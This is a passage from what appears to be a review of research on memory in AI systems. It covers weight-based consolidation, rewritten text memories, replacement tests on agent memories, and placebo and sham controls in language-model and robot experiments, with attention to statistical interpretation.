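| Model | Rank | Change from no consolidation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | +5.64 ± 2.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | +1.17 ± 3.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 128 | +0.62 ± 2.96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 128 | −0.10 ± 1.24 |

All five runs at rank 256 improved, and Zahn and colleagues suggest that the smaller adapters lacked the capacity to benefit. But the matched single-domain test used rank 128, where cross-domain material had no clear effect either. The results therefore do not establish that cross-domain consolidation works better than single-domain consolidation. Establishing that would require testing both at rank 256.

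The test questions also limit what we can conclude from the gain. In one example, the user says only "hi" and any helpful reply counts as correct, so improvement on such items is little evidence of what the model remembers.

Zahn and colleagues did use shuffled pairings in a separate system, which prompts a language model to find connections between stored notes from two scientific fields. A judge accepted the proposed connections for all five real pairs of fields, but for at most one of five random pairs. The result is promising, but the test was small and measured whether new ideas were plausible, not whether old facts were retained.

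### Rewriting a memory from corrupted text

Consolidation can also happen outside the weights. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a text memory and had it rewrite that memory each night from the day's conversations. The experiment tested a theory that dreams help the brain generalise by distorting experience. It covered ten simulated days and three conversation histories, with 84 answerable questions for each history:

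| Nightly procedure | Answers recalled at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| No rewrite, most recent text kept | 14 |
| Plain rewrite | 76 |
| Rewrite with wrong details in 40% of messages | 60 |
| Rewrite with random text in 40% of messages | 76 |

The gain from 14% to 76% is partly due to a weak baseline. The final memory could hold 117,000 tokens, but each day's conversations contained 130,000. Without rewriting, the memory held only part of the last day's conversations, while the rewritten memory could include facts from all ten days. A baseline that kept a random selection of messages from all ten days would separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of wider coverage.

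The corrupted versions are closer to matched controls because they keep the rewriting procedure and change the content. The agent recognised the random text from *Moby-Dick* and left it out of its memory. It often stored the wrong details as facts, even when another message had the right ones. In such cases it answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 75% after a plain rewrite.

No kind of corruption improved the agent's ability to apply what it had learned to new tasks. This is weak evidence against a small benefit, because the test used only 12 facts per history and the results varied widely.

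### From a measurable write to useful behaviour

In *EVAF*, Han (2026) first examines internal signs of consolidation, then looks for changes in behaviour. The system updates a model's weights only when a text is both emotionally charged and surprising to the model. Surprise is the model's loss on the text, which Han measured immediately before and after each update while holding the system's temporary memory fixed.

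Loss on the selected text fell in all 22 updates across four models. When Han disabled the optimiser, the part of the training code that changes the weights, the change in loss was exactly zero. This control rules out measurement error and shows that the weight change caused the fall. Loss also fell on the replayed texts, which were part of the same update. But training on a text normally lowers the loss on it, so neither result shows that the model learned anything it could use elsewhere.

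The behavioural test measured how often the models' output reflected the stored content when the prompt didn't mention it. For GPT-2, the average was 54% after consolidation and 1% without it, but the standard deviation over four runs was 44 points and the difference was not statistically significant. On a test of exact facts, retrieving the original text worked better than any method that changed the weights. Han therefore presents the two approaches as complementary, with weight updates shaping an agent's general character and retrieval supplying specific details.

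### When likelihood moves before the answer

An internal change that has not affected the output may also be an early stage of a successful update. Ren and Wu (2026) tracked this process in *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* They taught a 4-billion-parameter model sets of four facts, such as a drink and a colour, then changed one fact while continuing to train on the other three.

The main experiment compared two training histories that contained the same changes in a different order. Each produced 192 test answers about changed facts:

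| Training steps after the change | Old answer given | New answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 174 and 166 | 12 and 14 |
| 32 | 0 and 0 | 190 and 188 |

After eight steps, the model had seen the changed fact only twice and still gave the old answer about nine times out of ten, but the new answer had become much more probable relative to the old one. The researchers measured the likelihood margin, which is negative while the old answer is more probable than the new one. In the first history, the median margin rose from −9.596 before the update to −2.881 after eight steps. Assuming natural logarithms, the old answer went from about 14,700 times as probable as the new one to about 18 times.

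An example with only two possible answers shows why the output did not change. Suppose the model always gives the more probable answer, and each round of training adds 1.5 to the margin:

| Rounds | Margin | Probability of new answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 1.8% | Old |
| 1 | −2.5 | 7.6% | Old |
| 2 | −1.0 | 26.9% | Old |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62.2% | New |
| 4 | 2.0 | 88.1% | New |

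Each round changes the margin by the same amount, but only the third changes the answer. A test after two rounds would show no change in behaviour, although the model is already two-thirds of the way to the new answer. If many facts start with similar margins, their answers will change at about the same time and accuracy will appear to jump.

A rising margin does not guarantee that the answer will change, because training could stop or lose its effect before the margin reaches zero. If there are more than two possible answers, a third could also become the most probable.

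The starting margin did not predict which models would change first either. Ren and Wu trained another model for the same number of steps before the update, but kept its facts unchanged for most of that time. Its median margin started lower, at −11.371, but reached +1.367 after eight steps. At that point it had all four facts right in 103 of 192 cases, compared with 12 for each of the changing histories. A model with 128 preparation steps instead of 1,152 had all four right in 102 cases. The slow start after a changing history therefore seems to depend on what the model had learned before rather than how long it had trained.

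By 32 steps, the order had reversed. The models with changing histories got all four facts right in 182 and 175 cases, while the model with the stable history did so in 164. A comparison at a single number of steps could therefore favour either kind of history, depending on the number chosen. The tests covered only four sets of facts, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for other material.

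## Replacing the memories of language model agents

Many language model agents keep the same weights after deployment, so they carry information from one task to the next only through notes in an external store. Because these notes are ordinary text, researchers can remove or replace them and rerun the same task, which is much harder to do with a fact stored in weights.

### How a stored note reaches an action

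*Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a survey by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the cycle that language model agents with memory repeat. The agent receives an observation, searches its memory store, adds the retrieved entries to its prompt and acts. It may then write, merge or delete entries.

A correct memory doesn't help if the search misses it or the agent doesn't apply it, and the search alone can miss a large share of the memories an agent needs. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tested questions about long conversations with room for six memories in the prompt. The search never returned 54% of the memories needed for the benchmark LongMemEval and 67% of those needed for a second benchmark, LoCoMo. The LongMemEval score was near 0.2 when any necessary memory was missing and 0.73 when the search returned them all.

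Some benchmarks don't require a memory store. Jiang and colleagues point out that a LoCoMo conversation has only about 20,000 tokens, so it fits in the context window of most current models.

### Replacing raw records and condensed lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents depend on what their memories contain, a property they call *experience faithfulness*. They distinguish raw records, which are step-by-step logs of earlier tasks, from condensed lessons, which are short pieces of advice that a model writes from those logs. They studied four frameworks:

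| Framework | Memory in the prompt | When the agent collects it |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Raw records and lessons | Before testing |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Raw records and lessons | During testing |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons only | During testing |
| G-Memory (several agents) | Two sets of raw records, and lessons | Before and during testing |

The experiments covered 13 models and nine environments, including question answering, mathematics, online shopping and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The researchers changed the memories in these ways:

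| Replacement | Raw records | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading kept, content removed | Heading kept, content removed |
| Shuffled | Steps put in random order | Not tested |
| Corrupted | Not tested | Some words replaced with error labels |
| Irrelevant | Records of unrelated tasks | General remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Not tested | Strings of punctuation |

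Changing the raw records usually hurt performance, while changing the lessons often made little difference. On ALFWorld with G-Memory, the success rates (%) included:

| Model | Memory | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Unchanged | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Agent's own raw records emptied | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Supplied raw records made irrelevant | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced by filler | 77.6 |
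| GPT-5.2 | Unchanged | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent's own raw records shuffled | 47.0 |

Qwen3 completed one fewer of ALFWorld's 134 tasks with filler in place of its memories, and 41 fewer with irrelevant records. In a question-answering test with ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its original lessons and 47–56% with the replacements.

The largest drops in performance may exaggerate how much the original records helped, because some of the substitutes are misleading. In one irrelevant record, the question is where a singer's father was born, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and answers "yes". Shuffled records show actions in an order that makes no sense. An agent that copies such examples can do worse than one with no examples. These results show that agents read raw records, but emptying or removing the records better measures their benefit.

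Replacing the lessons with filler is a much stronger test than corrupting them, because corruption leaves most of the advice readable. For example, one corrupted lesson still includes the advice to look up an exact name when search results conflict.

The results for ReasoningBank are harder to explain. Its agents have no raw records to use instead of the lessons, and removing the lessons section from the prompt lowered their success on all four groups of web tasks. But keeping the section and replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or punctuation had little effect. If this result is reliable, having the section in the prompt helps the agent even when its content is useless.

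### Did the agents ignore the lessons?

An agent might do as well with filler as with its lessons because it ignores the lessons, because they are too vague to help, or because it already knows what they contain. Zhao and colleagues offer evidence for all three explanations.

To see whether models ignored the lessons, the researchers used gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output. In Qwen3-32B, the lessons had little influence in any layer, raw records had a moderate influence, and the history of the current task dominated the later layers. However, they measured this only at the agent's last action, when advice about how to approach the task may no longer matter. The influence score for the lessons section also rose when they emptied it, so a high score does not necessarily mean the model is using information.

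To examine the quality of the lessons, researchers collected web tasks that an agent completed without the lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 62–79% of these failures, depending on the type of task. In one case, an agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. It cited a lesson that advised against opening an order's details when the total was visible, skipped the details page and failed. Without the lessons, it opened the page and succeeded.

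This agent did use its lessons. If lessons help with some tasks and harm others, replacing them can leave the average success rate unchanged even though the agent behaves differently on many tasks.

The third explanation fits tasks that mainly require general knowledge. On two sets of 100 questions that each combine several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 and 48 correctly with its original memory, and 63–65 and 43–47 with the various replacements. Changing the raw records affected these scores as little as changing the lessons did. The difference between the effects of the two kinds of memory was also smaller on other knowledge tests, such as FEVER and GPQA-Diamond.

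Zhao and colleagues found the same insensitivity to lessons in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own lessons, and larger models should write better ones, so the researchers conclude that poorly written lessons do not fully explain the insensitivity. But larger models may also need the lessons less. A better test would use lessons that include something the model could not know or work out, such as an access code.

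Agents can act on short stored text. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, gave assistants 100 questions about everyday decisions and added one line to their memory saying that the user "prefers short, simple answers". The share of answers that left out critical information, such as a safety warning, rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Short answers could still include such information, as when Gemini was asked where to put a generator and once kept the advice about distance in a 23-word reply.

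That comparison did not include an irrelevant line of the same length as a control. In another part of the study, describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers increased omissions by 7–12 percentage points in three of the five models, compared with adding three irrelevant lines. A preference may have more effect than a lesson because it applies to every answer and the model would not otherwise do what it describes.

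### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

The content of lessons can strongly affect how an agent performs when it has nothing else to rely on. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the raw records the same and changed how a model turned them into lessons. On ALFWorld, agents scored 17–38 points lower with lessons updated batch by batch than with lessons written from all the records at once. Agents that ignored their lessons would not show this difference. In Zhao and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, agents also had raw records, which may have made the lessons redundant.

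Another experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of finding rules in coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available, it could solve only about 53% of the same puzzles after ten rounds. It still solved all of them after 50 rounds when it wrote lessons from all the puzzles together.

Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved overstates its performance without memory, because some of those successes were lucky. A larger experiment used 33 puzzles and ten runs. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% per run, although it solved each puzzle at least once. The average was 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten. This loss of 20 points is substantial, but smaller than the loss measured from a 100% baseline.

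To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| Update method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Add and rewrite lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw records instead | 76.6 |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging step. Forbidding rewriting recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points lost. Hiding the earlier lessons as well recovered another 20 points, so errors in old lessons seem to have spread to new ones.

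Stronger models had similar problems when they managed their own memory over 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% with it, and ended at 48%, still above its score without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 28% without memory, peaked at 40%, and ended at 18%. Each peak is the highest of several measurements, so chance probably explains part of each decline.

Raw records often work better than lessons, but not always. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all the raw records and 58–85% with lessons. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one method of writing lessons and at most 70% with raw records. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw records can't be a permanent solution, because they keep growing.

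### Estimating the value of one memory

The simplest way to measure how much a single memory entry matters is to have the agent answer the same question with and without it. Replacing a whole section of memory does not show which entries matter. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested individual memories this way on 87 questions based on LoCoMo. With answers scored from 0 to 1, useful memories raised the score by an average of 0.307, irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009, and deliberately misleading ones lowered it by 0.033.

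Srivastava's method keeps a memory only if it improves the answer and scores at least as well as an altered version of itself. The final answers scored 0.846, barely above the 0.839 from an ordinary similarity search. The method also has two advantages that a working assistant would lack: the correct answer, which it needs to calculate each memory's value, and labels that identify the harmful memories. Testing memories one at a time can undervalue memories that are useful only together.

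Records of an agent's normal use can give a badly misleading estimate of how a note affects its success. Suppose the software retrieves the note only for hard tasks. The agent completes 60% of them with the note and would complete 40% without it. It completes 90% of easy tasks, for which the note is never retrieved. Comparing logged tasks with and without the note would suggest that it lowers success by 30 points, although it raises success on hard tasks by 20 points.

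A memory that the search never retrieves causes a more basic problem. Behnam and Wang write the value of keeping a memory, for a given question, as:

value = probability of retrieval × improvement when retrieved

If the probability of retrieving a memory is zero, its value is zero, because deleting it from the store changes nothing, however useful it would have been in the prompt. More logs of the same kind can't show what it might have contributed. If the search always retrieves a memory for a certain kind of question, the logs contain no cases where the agent answered such a question without it.

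Their solution is to reserve some of the prompt for randomly chosen memories. For example, with two reserved places, 90 runs and 32 candidate memories, each memory appears five or six times. A memory's estimated value is the average score in the runs that include it minus the average in the others. If the averages were 0.70 over six runs and 0.45 over the other 84, the estimate would be 0.25. With a typical standard deviation of 0.4 in the scores, the standard error would be about 0.17, so six appearances give only a rough estimate.

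Behnam and Wang compared random retrieval with randomly removing memories from the store. They measured how often each method gave a necessary memory a higher estimated value than an unnecessary one, where guessing would give 0.50. Random retrieval scored 0.66 and random removal scored 0.54. The entire advantage came from memories that the normal search rarely or never returned.

The method does not solve the problem of which memories to delete. A memory's value for one question hardly predicted its value for others, with a correlation of at most 0.10. The researchers also made sure the candidates included the necessary memories, but the three practical selection rules they tried found almost none of them. Random retrieval also uses space that better memories could fill, and the system still needs some way to score its answers.

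*ConMem* (2026) writes three test requests for each memory instead of waiting for real questions: one where the memory is relevant, one where it is irrelevant and one where using it would be a mistake. It then compares answers with and without the memory. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) adds controls in which the agent receives random records or records that belong to other decisions. In another control, the agent has no stored memory but generates five candidate solutions, to check whether extra computation explains the benefit of memory.

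### Is retrieved text a memory or a memo?

In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue that this kind of storage should not be called memory. They compare it to a diary, which helps only when its owner consults it. An agent may perform better as its store grows, but its weights do not change, and it loses access to what it learned from the notes if they are unavailable. They argue that agents also need a separate, carefully controlled way to move selected experience into weights.

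Their mathematical argument concerns combinations of known concepts. With k concepts there are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the store contains correct answers for n pairs, and the model gets at most a share a of the other pairs right by reasoning from retrieved examples. Then:

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

Reaching a target accuracy t therefore requires at least N(t − a)/(1 − a) stored examples. For 100 concepts, N is 4,950, so if a is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the store needs at least 3,713 examples. For 200 concepts, it needs at least 14,925. A suitable learner that changes its weights could learn the underlying rule, and the number of examples it needs would depend on the rule's complexity rather than the number of pairs.

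The conclusion depends heavily on a. If the model can work out the rule from examples in its prompt and reach 90% on new pairs, the minimum falls to zero. Longer contexts, better retrieval and better prompting can raise a. Xu and colleagues accept this, but reply that the model still loses the ability when the examples are no longer in its prompt.

The argument also assumes that training finds the general rule, but in practice it often doesn't. The fine-tuned models studied by Dai and colleagues, for example, recalled almost every new fact but could rarely chain two of them. In the RippleEdits experiments, putting a fact in the prompt led to better inferences than editing it into the weights.

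Jiang and colleagues define agent memory as working through retrieval, without changing weights. Removing this memory can have large effects. In results collected by Du, replacing an active memory system with a long context reduced task completion from over 80% to about 45%. That comparison shows the value of the whole system, but not that the agent has learned anything it could use without its stored memories.

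Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "memory", but the claim about performance is testable. Xu and colleagues propose giving a retrieval system and one whose weights change the same experience and resources, then testing both on new combinations. They would abandon the performance claim for any domain where the retrieval system consistently performed as well. They report no such test on a frontier model.

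### Evidence from deployed assistants

The most direct evidence from everyday use comes from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Its agents save facts about a code repository, along with the locations of the supporting code. Later agents receive the most recent entries, with instructions to check the code at those locations before using the facts. GitHub (2026) compared agents with and without this feature in real work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without. Positive feedback on automated code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. In March 2026, GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual paying users (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

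These experiments are good evidence that the feature as a whole improves results, although GitHub ran them itself and did not publish the number of cases. They don't show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the memories, because no group of agents received irrelevant memories. Checking the cited code may help even when the memory adds nothing.

Studies of real ChatGPT memory entries mainly show how ChatGPT writes them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries and found that users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 4% of cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates and found such requests in 4.6%. These percentages don't measure whether the entries changed later answers.

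*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It had 87 people compare answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, written with and without personal memories. When the model was told to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was told to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers generated the answers outside ChatGPT, using three companies' models, and chose pairs in which memory had made a large difference. The percentages therefore don't describe ordinary use of any product, but they show that a memory can clearly change an answer without making users prefer it.

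## Experiments with placebo and sham updates

Updates can have side effects. Replay changes how much a model trains as well as which facts it sees, a memory makes the prompt longer, and even a trivial change to a model's weights can alter rounding in later calculations. Comparing a system with and without an update therefore shows only whether the update's content and side effects together made a difference.

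A *sham update* applies the same procedure as the real update but leaves out the content under test. A *placebo memory* matches the real memory in form and size, but its useful content is removed or mismatched. Both work like the dummy pills in medical trials. If the real update or memory does better than its dummy version, its content probably made the difference.

### Gains from the wrong document

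Prompt length is the easiest of these differences to control. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends adding random text of equal length whenever researchers study how example questions in a prompt change a model's internal states. Without that control, they can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of a longer prompt.

*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that convert a document into a few vectors, which a language model reads in place of the text. One of these systems, xRAG, uses a single vector per passage. On TriviaQA questions, it had an F1 score of 19.4 without a passage, 29.9 with the passage retrieved for the question, and 24.8 with a passage retrieved for a different question. About half of the gain therefore did not require the right passage. F1 measures word overlap with an accepted answer and penalises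 extra words. The wrong passage had no clear effect on how often the output contained an accepted answer, so it may have helped mainly by making the answers shorter.

Removing a memory from a trained model can be just as misleading. Oh and colleagues trained a memory module that received the same input for every document, so it could not carry facts about the current one. When they set its output to zero, F1 on questions about scientific papers still fell by 5.7 points, because the model had come to rely on that output. A module trained on the real documents did better, which is the evidence that content also helped.

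They also compared nine memory systems with models trained from the start without memory. In a task about generated stories, all nine got worse when their memory was set to zero, but four did worse than the model trained without memory even with their memory intact. In another experiment, memory appeared to help only because the comparison model had deteriorated. A change in training raised the loss from 2.32 to 2.49 with memory and from 2.32 to 3.27 without it. Both losses are higher than the 1.89 that a predictor would get by treating all possible answers as equally likely.

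In some cases, the content of a memory clearly matters. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections, keeping the search results the same and varying a short memory about the user. When the memory expressed a preference for a publisher, the share of answers that cited that publisher among their first three sources rose by 33–39 percentage points. A longer prompt alone would be unlikely to favour the publisher that the memory named.

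### Seven versions of one memory

The most detailed set of controls comes from robotics. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, studied models that take camera images and instructions and control a simulated robot arm. Most of the systems they tested have *learned memories*, which store internal vectors from earlier moments instead of text. Their Interventional Memory Evaluation Protocol runs the same task several times with different versions of the memory:

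| Condition | What the researchers do | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on (A) | Leave the memory as it is | The reference for the other conditions |
| Blocked (N) | Stop the robot reading the memory, or empty it | The value of having memory at all |
| Exact repeat (C) | Run the reference condition again | Randomness in the simulation |
| Smallest numerical change (U) | Move every stored number to the next value the computer can represent | Sensitivity to rounding |
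| Same-fact replacement (S) | Swap in a record from another run that contains the same key fact | The effect of replacing a record |
| Different-fact replacement (T) | Swap in a record that contains a different key fact | The effect of replacing a record and changing the fact |
| Correct answer supplied (O) | Give the robot the right fact or decision | The best result that memory could achieve |

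Suppose the robot attempts n tasks under the reference condition and again after a change. Let b be the number of tasks where it succeeds with the original memory but fails after the change, and c the number where the reverse happens. The protocol uses three quantities:

- *Net benefit*: D = (b − c) / n
- *Flip rate*: ρ = (b + c) / n
- *Fact specificity*: θ = ρ for different-fact replacement − ρ for same-fact replacement

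For example, suppose that different-fact replacement turns 12 successes into failures and 8 failures into successes in 100 tasks. D is only 4 percentage points, but ρ is 20%, because most of the changes cancel out in the average. If same-fact replacement flips 17 outcomes, θ is 3 points, and nearly all the flips come from replacing a record, whatever fact it contains. If same-fact replacement flips only 2 outcomes, θ is 18 points, and the robot's success depends heavily on the fact.

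θ measures only the effect of the chosen fact. A memory that helps in some other way, for example by recording how the arm was moving, could have a θ of zero and still be useful.

### Outcomes that flip when the facts stay the same

Luo and colleagues ran the replacement tests on a task called Remember Color. The robot sees a coloured cube, which then disappears, and has to pick the cube of the same colour from three or five candidates. It attempts each task twice, and during the second attempt it can read records from the first. The researchers changed these records between the attempts. Over 388 pairs of runs, the outcome of the second attempt changed at these rates:

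| Change to the memory | Outcomes changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0 |
| Smallest numerical change | 11.9 |
| Same-fact replacement | 13.1 |
| Different-fact replacement | 14.2 |

The difference between the first and last rows is not enough to show that the robot relied on the remembered colour, because the smallest possible change to the stored numbers had almost as large an effect. Presumably, a tiny difference in an early movement grows as the robot reacts to its own new position.

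The 11.9% may include flips caused by the installation routine as well as flips caused by rounding. The researchers used this routine to write the altered records into memory in the last three conditions, but skipped it in the exact repeat. Reinstalling the original records unchanged would separate the two effects.

θ averaged 1.0 percentage point across the three-colour and five-colour versions, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.4. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to treat anything within 7.5 points of zero as practically equivalent to zero, and the whole interval falls within that range. Still, the upper end of the interval is almost a third of the flip rate for different-fact replacement, so the fact may have a modest effect.

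The experiment is weak evidence about whether robots can use stored facts. The robot sees the coloured cube again at the start of the second attempt, so it does not need the record. It also did barely better than chance, succeeding 34.0% of the time with three colours and 23.5% with five, where guessing would give 33.3% and 20.0%. Changing what a robot remembers can't lower its success rate much if it is mostly guessing.

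The third problem is that some robots may have received only part of the changed fact. During the second attempt, the memory system merged some of the replacement records with new observations. Every decision drew on at least one intact replacement record in only 70–83% of runs, depending on the condition. These figures understate how much of the new content reached the robots, since a merged record keeps six of its eight replaced fields.

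Luo and colleagues also devised the overall framework and its criteria after collecting all the data, although they had fixed some individual tests in advance. One of the later criteria looks too strict. An effect counts as fact-specific only if θ exceeds both zero and the flip rate from the smallest numerical change. But θ already subtracts the effects of rounding and installation, because same-fact replacement includes them. In Remember Color, θ would have to exceed 15 points to meet the extra condition.

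### Is a scrambled memory better than none?

In another task, Shell Game, the robot sees which of three cups is the right one before the cups close and look identical. The researchers then blanked the camera for the rest of the run. In one such experiment, reading memory raised success from 69.5% to 73.5%, a small but statistically detectable gain. They also ran 400 pairs in which they altered the stored numbers each time the robot read them. For the standard version of the memory system, the results were:

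| Change to the memory | Outcomes changed (%) | Fall in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest numerical change | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Numbers shuffled within each record | 6.75 | 4.75 |
| Random numbers with the same average and spread | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| Reading blocked | 6.25 | 4.25 |

Rounding explains little in this experiment. The robot did about as badly with a scrambled memory as with none, although it still processed the same quantity of numbers. The small benefit of memory therefore seems to depend on intact content and not just on extra computation. But scrambling a record destroys everything in it, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot remembered the right cup. The robot could also succeed without remembering, because touching the right cup counted as a success even if it had touched a wrong one first. In a separate test with the camera on, the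 robot visited the right cup first in only about half of its successful runs, with or without memory.

The researchers also trained a new memory component for this model on recorded demonstrations. Its prediction error on other demonstrations was 0.228 with an empty memory, 0.148 with a mismatched one and 0.123 with the true one, so the mismatched memory produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the true one did. When the trained model controlled the robot, it succeeded in 10.2% of runs with its memory and 18.4% with the memory emptied. The original model succeeded in about 40%. The demonstrations came from an expert and were much shorter than the robot's own runs, which may explain the failure, but the researchers did not test this.

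### A task that requires memory

Luo and colleagues built ChainBench to make memory necessary. In one episode, the robot learns which drawer is the right one for an object. Later episodes add records about other things. Finally, the robot faces closed drawers that look the same whatever the answer, and it must commit to one of two. The results for 202 such chains of episodes were:

| Condition | Right drawer chosen (%) | Task completed (%) |
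|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.0 | 39.1 |
| Shuffled records | 51.5 | 38.6 |
| Original fact, later changes ignored | 52.0 | 39.1 |
| Full memory | 100 | 74.3 |
| Correct answer supplied | 100 | 74.3 |

The shuffled records work as a placebo, providing just as much memory as the real ones but no benefit. Recording the robot's choice separately from task completion also shows that, with full memory, the robot always chose correctly and failed only in carrying out the choice.

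The last two rows match exactly because the researchers recorded two physical attempts for each chain and reused them in every condition, so the same choice always led to the same result. This removed physical randomness from the comparison. When they sent the robot identical instructions again, about 27% of individual outcomes changed, although the overall success rate with full memory stayed between 74% and 77%.

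That randomness would have made θ hard to measure on completed tasks, so they measured it on choices in 401 chains instead. The smallest numerical change and same-fact replacement altered no choices, while different-fact replacement altered all 401. θ was therefore 100 points, the maximum.

However, a fixed program made these choices by matching stored image features to known categories, with no language model involved. A program written to look up a fact should respond when the fact changes. The result confirms that the test can detect when a system uses a fact, but it doesn't show that a learned memory system would pass.

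The researchers had also arranged for the memory to hold the latest record. With only outdated records, the system chose correctly in none of the 97 chains where the fact had changed, far worse than with no memory. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a simple search by visual similarity did not find the relevant record in any of the 211 chains. The rise from 39.1% to 74.3% shows how much the right record helps once the system has kept and found it.

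### Placebo prompts and placebo adapters

Placebos can also test changes to a language model's weights. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) investigated whether small code-writing models benefit from information about their earlier errors. İşcan tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 difficult programming tasks and counted a task as solved if at least one of four attempts passed the public tests.

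In the prompt experiment, a controller turned the errors in failed programs into instructions for the next attempt and kept learning throughout. The placebo kept the task description and layout but replaced the error information with content-free text. Another control used errors from a different task.

For the weight experiment, İşcan trained two *adapters*, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. One learned from 1,964 real pairings of tasks and errors. The other learned from the same tasks and the same errors, but each task came with the errors from a different one. The results were:

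| Experiment | Version | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Real error information | 10 |
| Prompt | Same controller, no learning during the test | 7 |
| Prompt | Content-free placebo | 12 |
| Prompt | Errors from another task | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on real pairs | 8 |
| Weights | Adapter trained on mismatched pairs | 10 |
| Weights | No adapter | 8 |

The prompt results gave no evidence that the error information helped, because the placebo solved two more tasks than the learning controller. Without the placebo, the results would have looked encouraging, since the learning controller solved three more tasks than the version that did not learn. That difference met a threshold set in advance but was not statistically significant.

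Both adapters learned their training text almost perfectly, so training loss could not distinguish them. It fell by more than 99% for each, from 0.541 to 0.0018 with the real pairs and from 0.494 to 0.0014 with the mismatched ones. İşcan also confirmed that the adapter trained on real pairs was active. It changed the model's output, and switching it off restored the original output exactly.

A placebo can also be too weak. In a pilot, the content-free prompt accidentally omitted the task description as well as the error information, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan corrected this before the main experiment but matched only the number of attempts, not the exact length of the prompts, so length could still have affected the comparison.

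Unequal computation also distorted another comparison in the same project. A method that learned to divide its attempts among settings scored 6.0 percentage points higher than the best fixed setting, but it made 12 attempts per task and the fixed settings made 8. When both made 8, the advantage shrank to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### Why a tie is not proof of equivalence

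These results do not show that the real adapter and the placebo are equally good, or that error information is useless. The model with the real adapter and the model with no adapter each solved eight tasks, including four that the other missed. In the terms of the robot experiments, D was zero and the flip rate was 20%. Each version used its own random seeds, so some of those flips would have happened even with identical models.

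Only tasks that one adapter solved and the other did not can show which is better, and there were just four. The real adapter solved one of them and the placebo solved three. Even if the real adapter had solved all four, the one-sided p-value would have been 1/16, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the real adapter is no better than the placebo.

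The eight-all tie is similarly uninformative. If the number of tasks on which the results differed is treated as fixed at eight, the 95% confidence interval for the real adapter runs from about 14 percentage points worse than no adapter to 14 points better. İşcan designed the weight experiment to detect a lead of at least four tasks, or 10 points, and explicitly does not claim equivalence. Claiming equivalence would require deciding in advance how small a difference is negligible, as Luo and colleagues did for Remember Color, and then collecting enough data to rule out anything larger.

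### Two copies with the same rewards

These tests all measure a model's current behaviour, but an update can also change how the model responds to the next update. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested this with a *yoked* design, in which two subjects receive the same outcomes but only one controls them. Psychologists developed the design for animal experiments. In a well-known one, pairs of dogs received identical electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could stop them.

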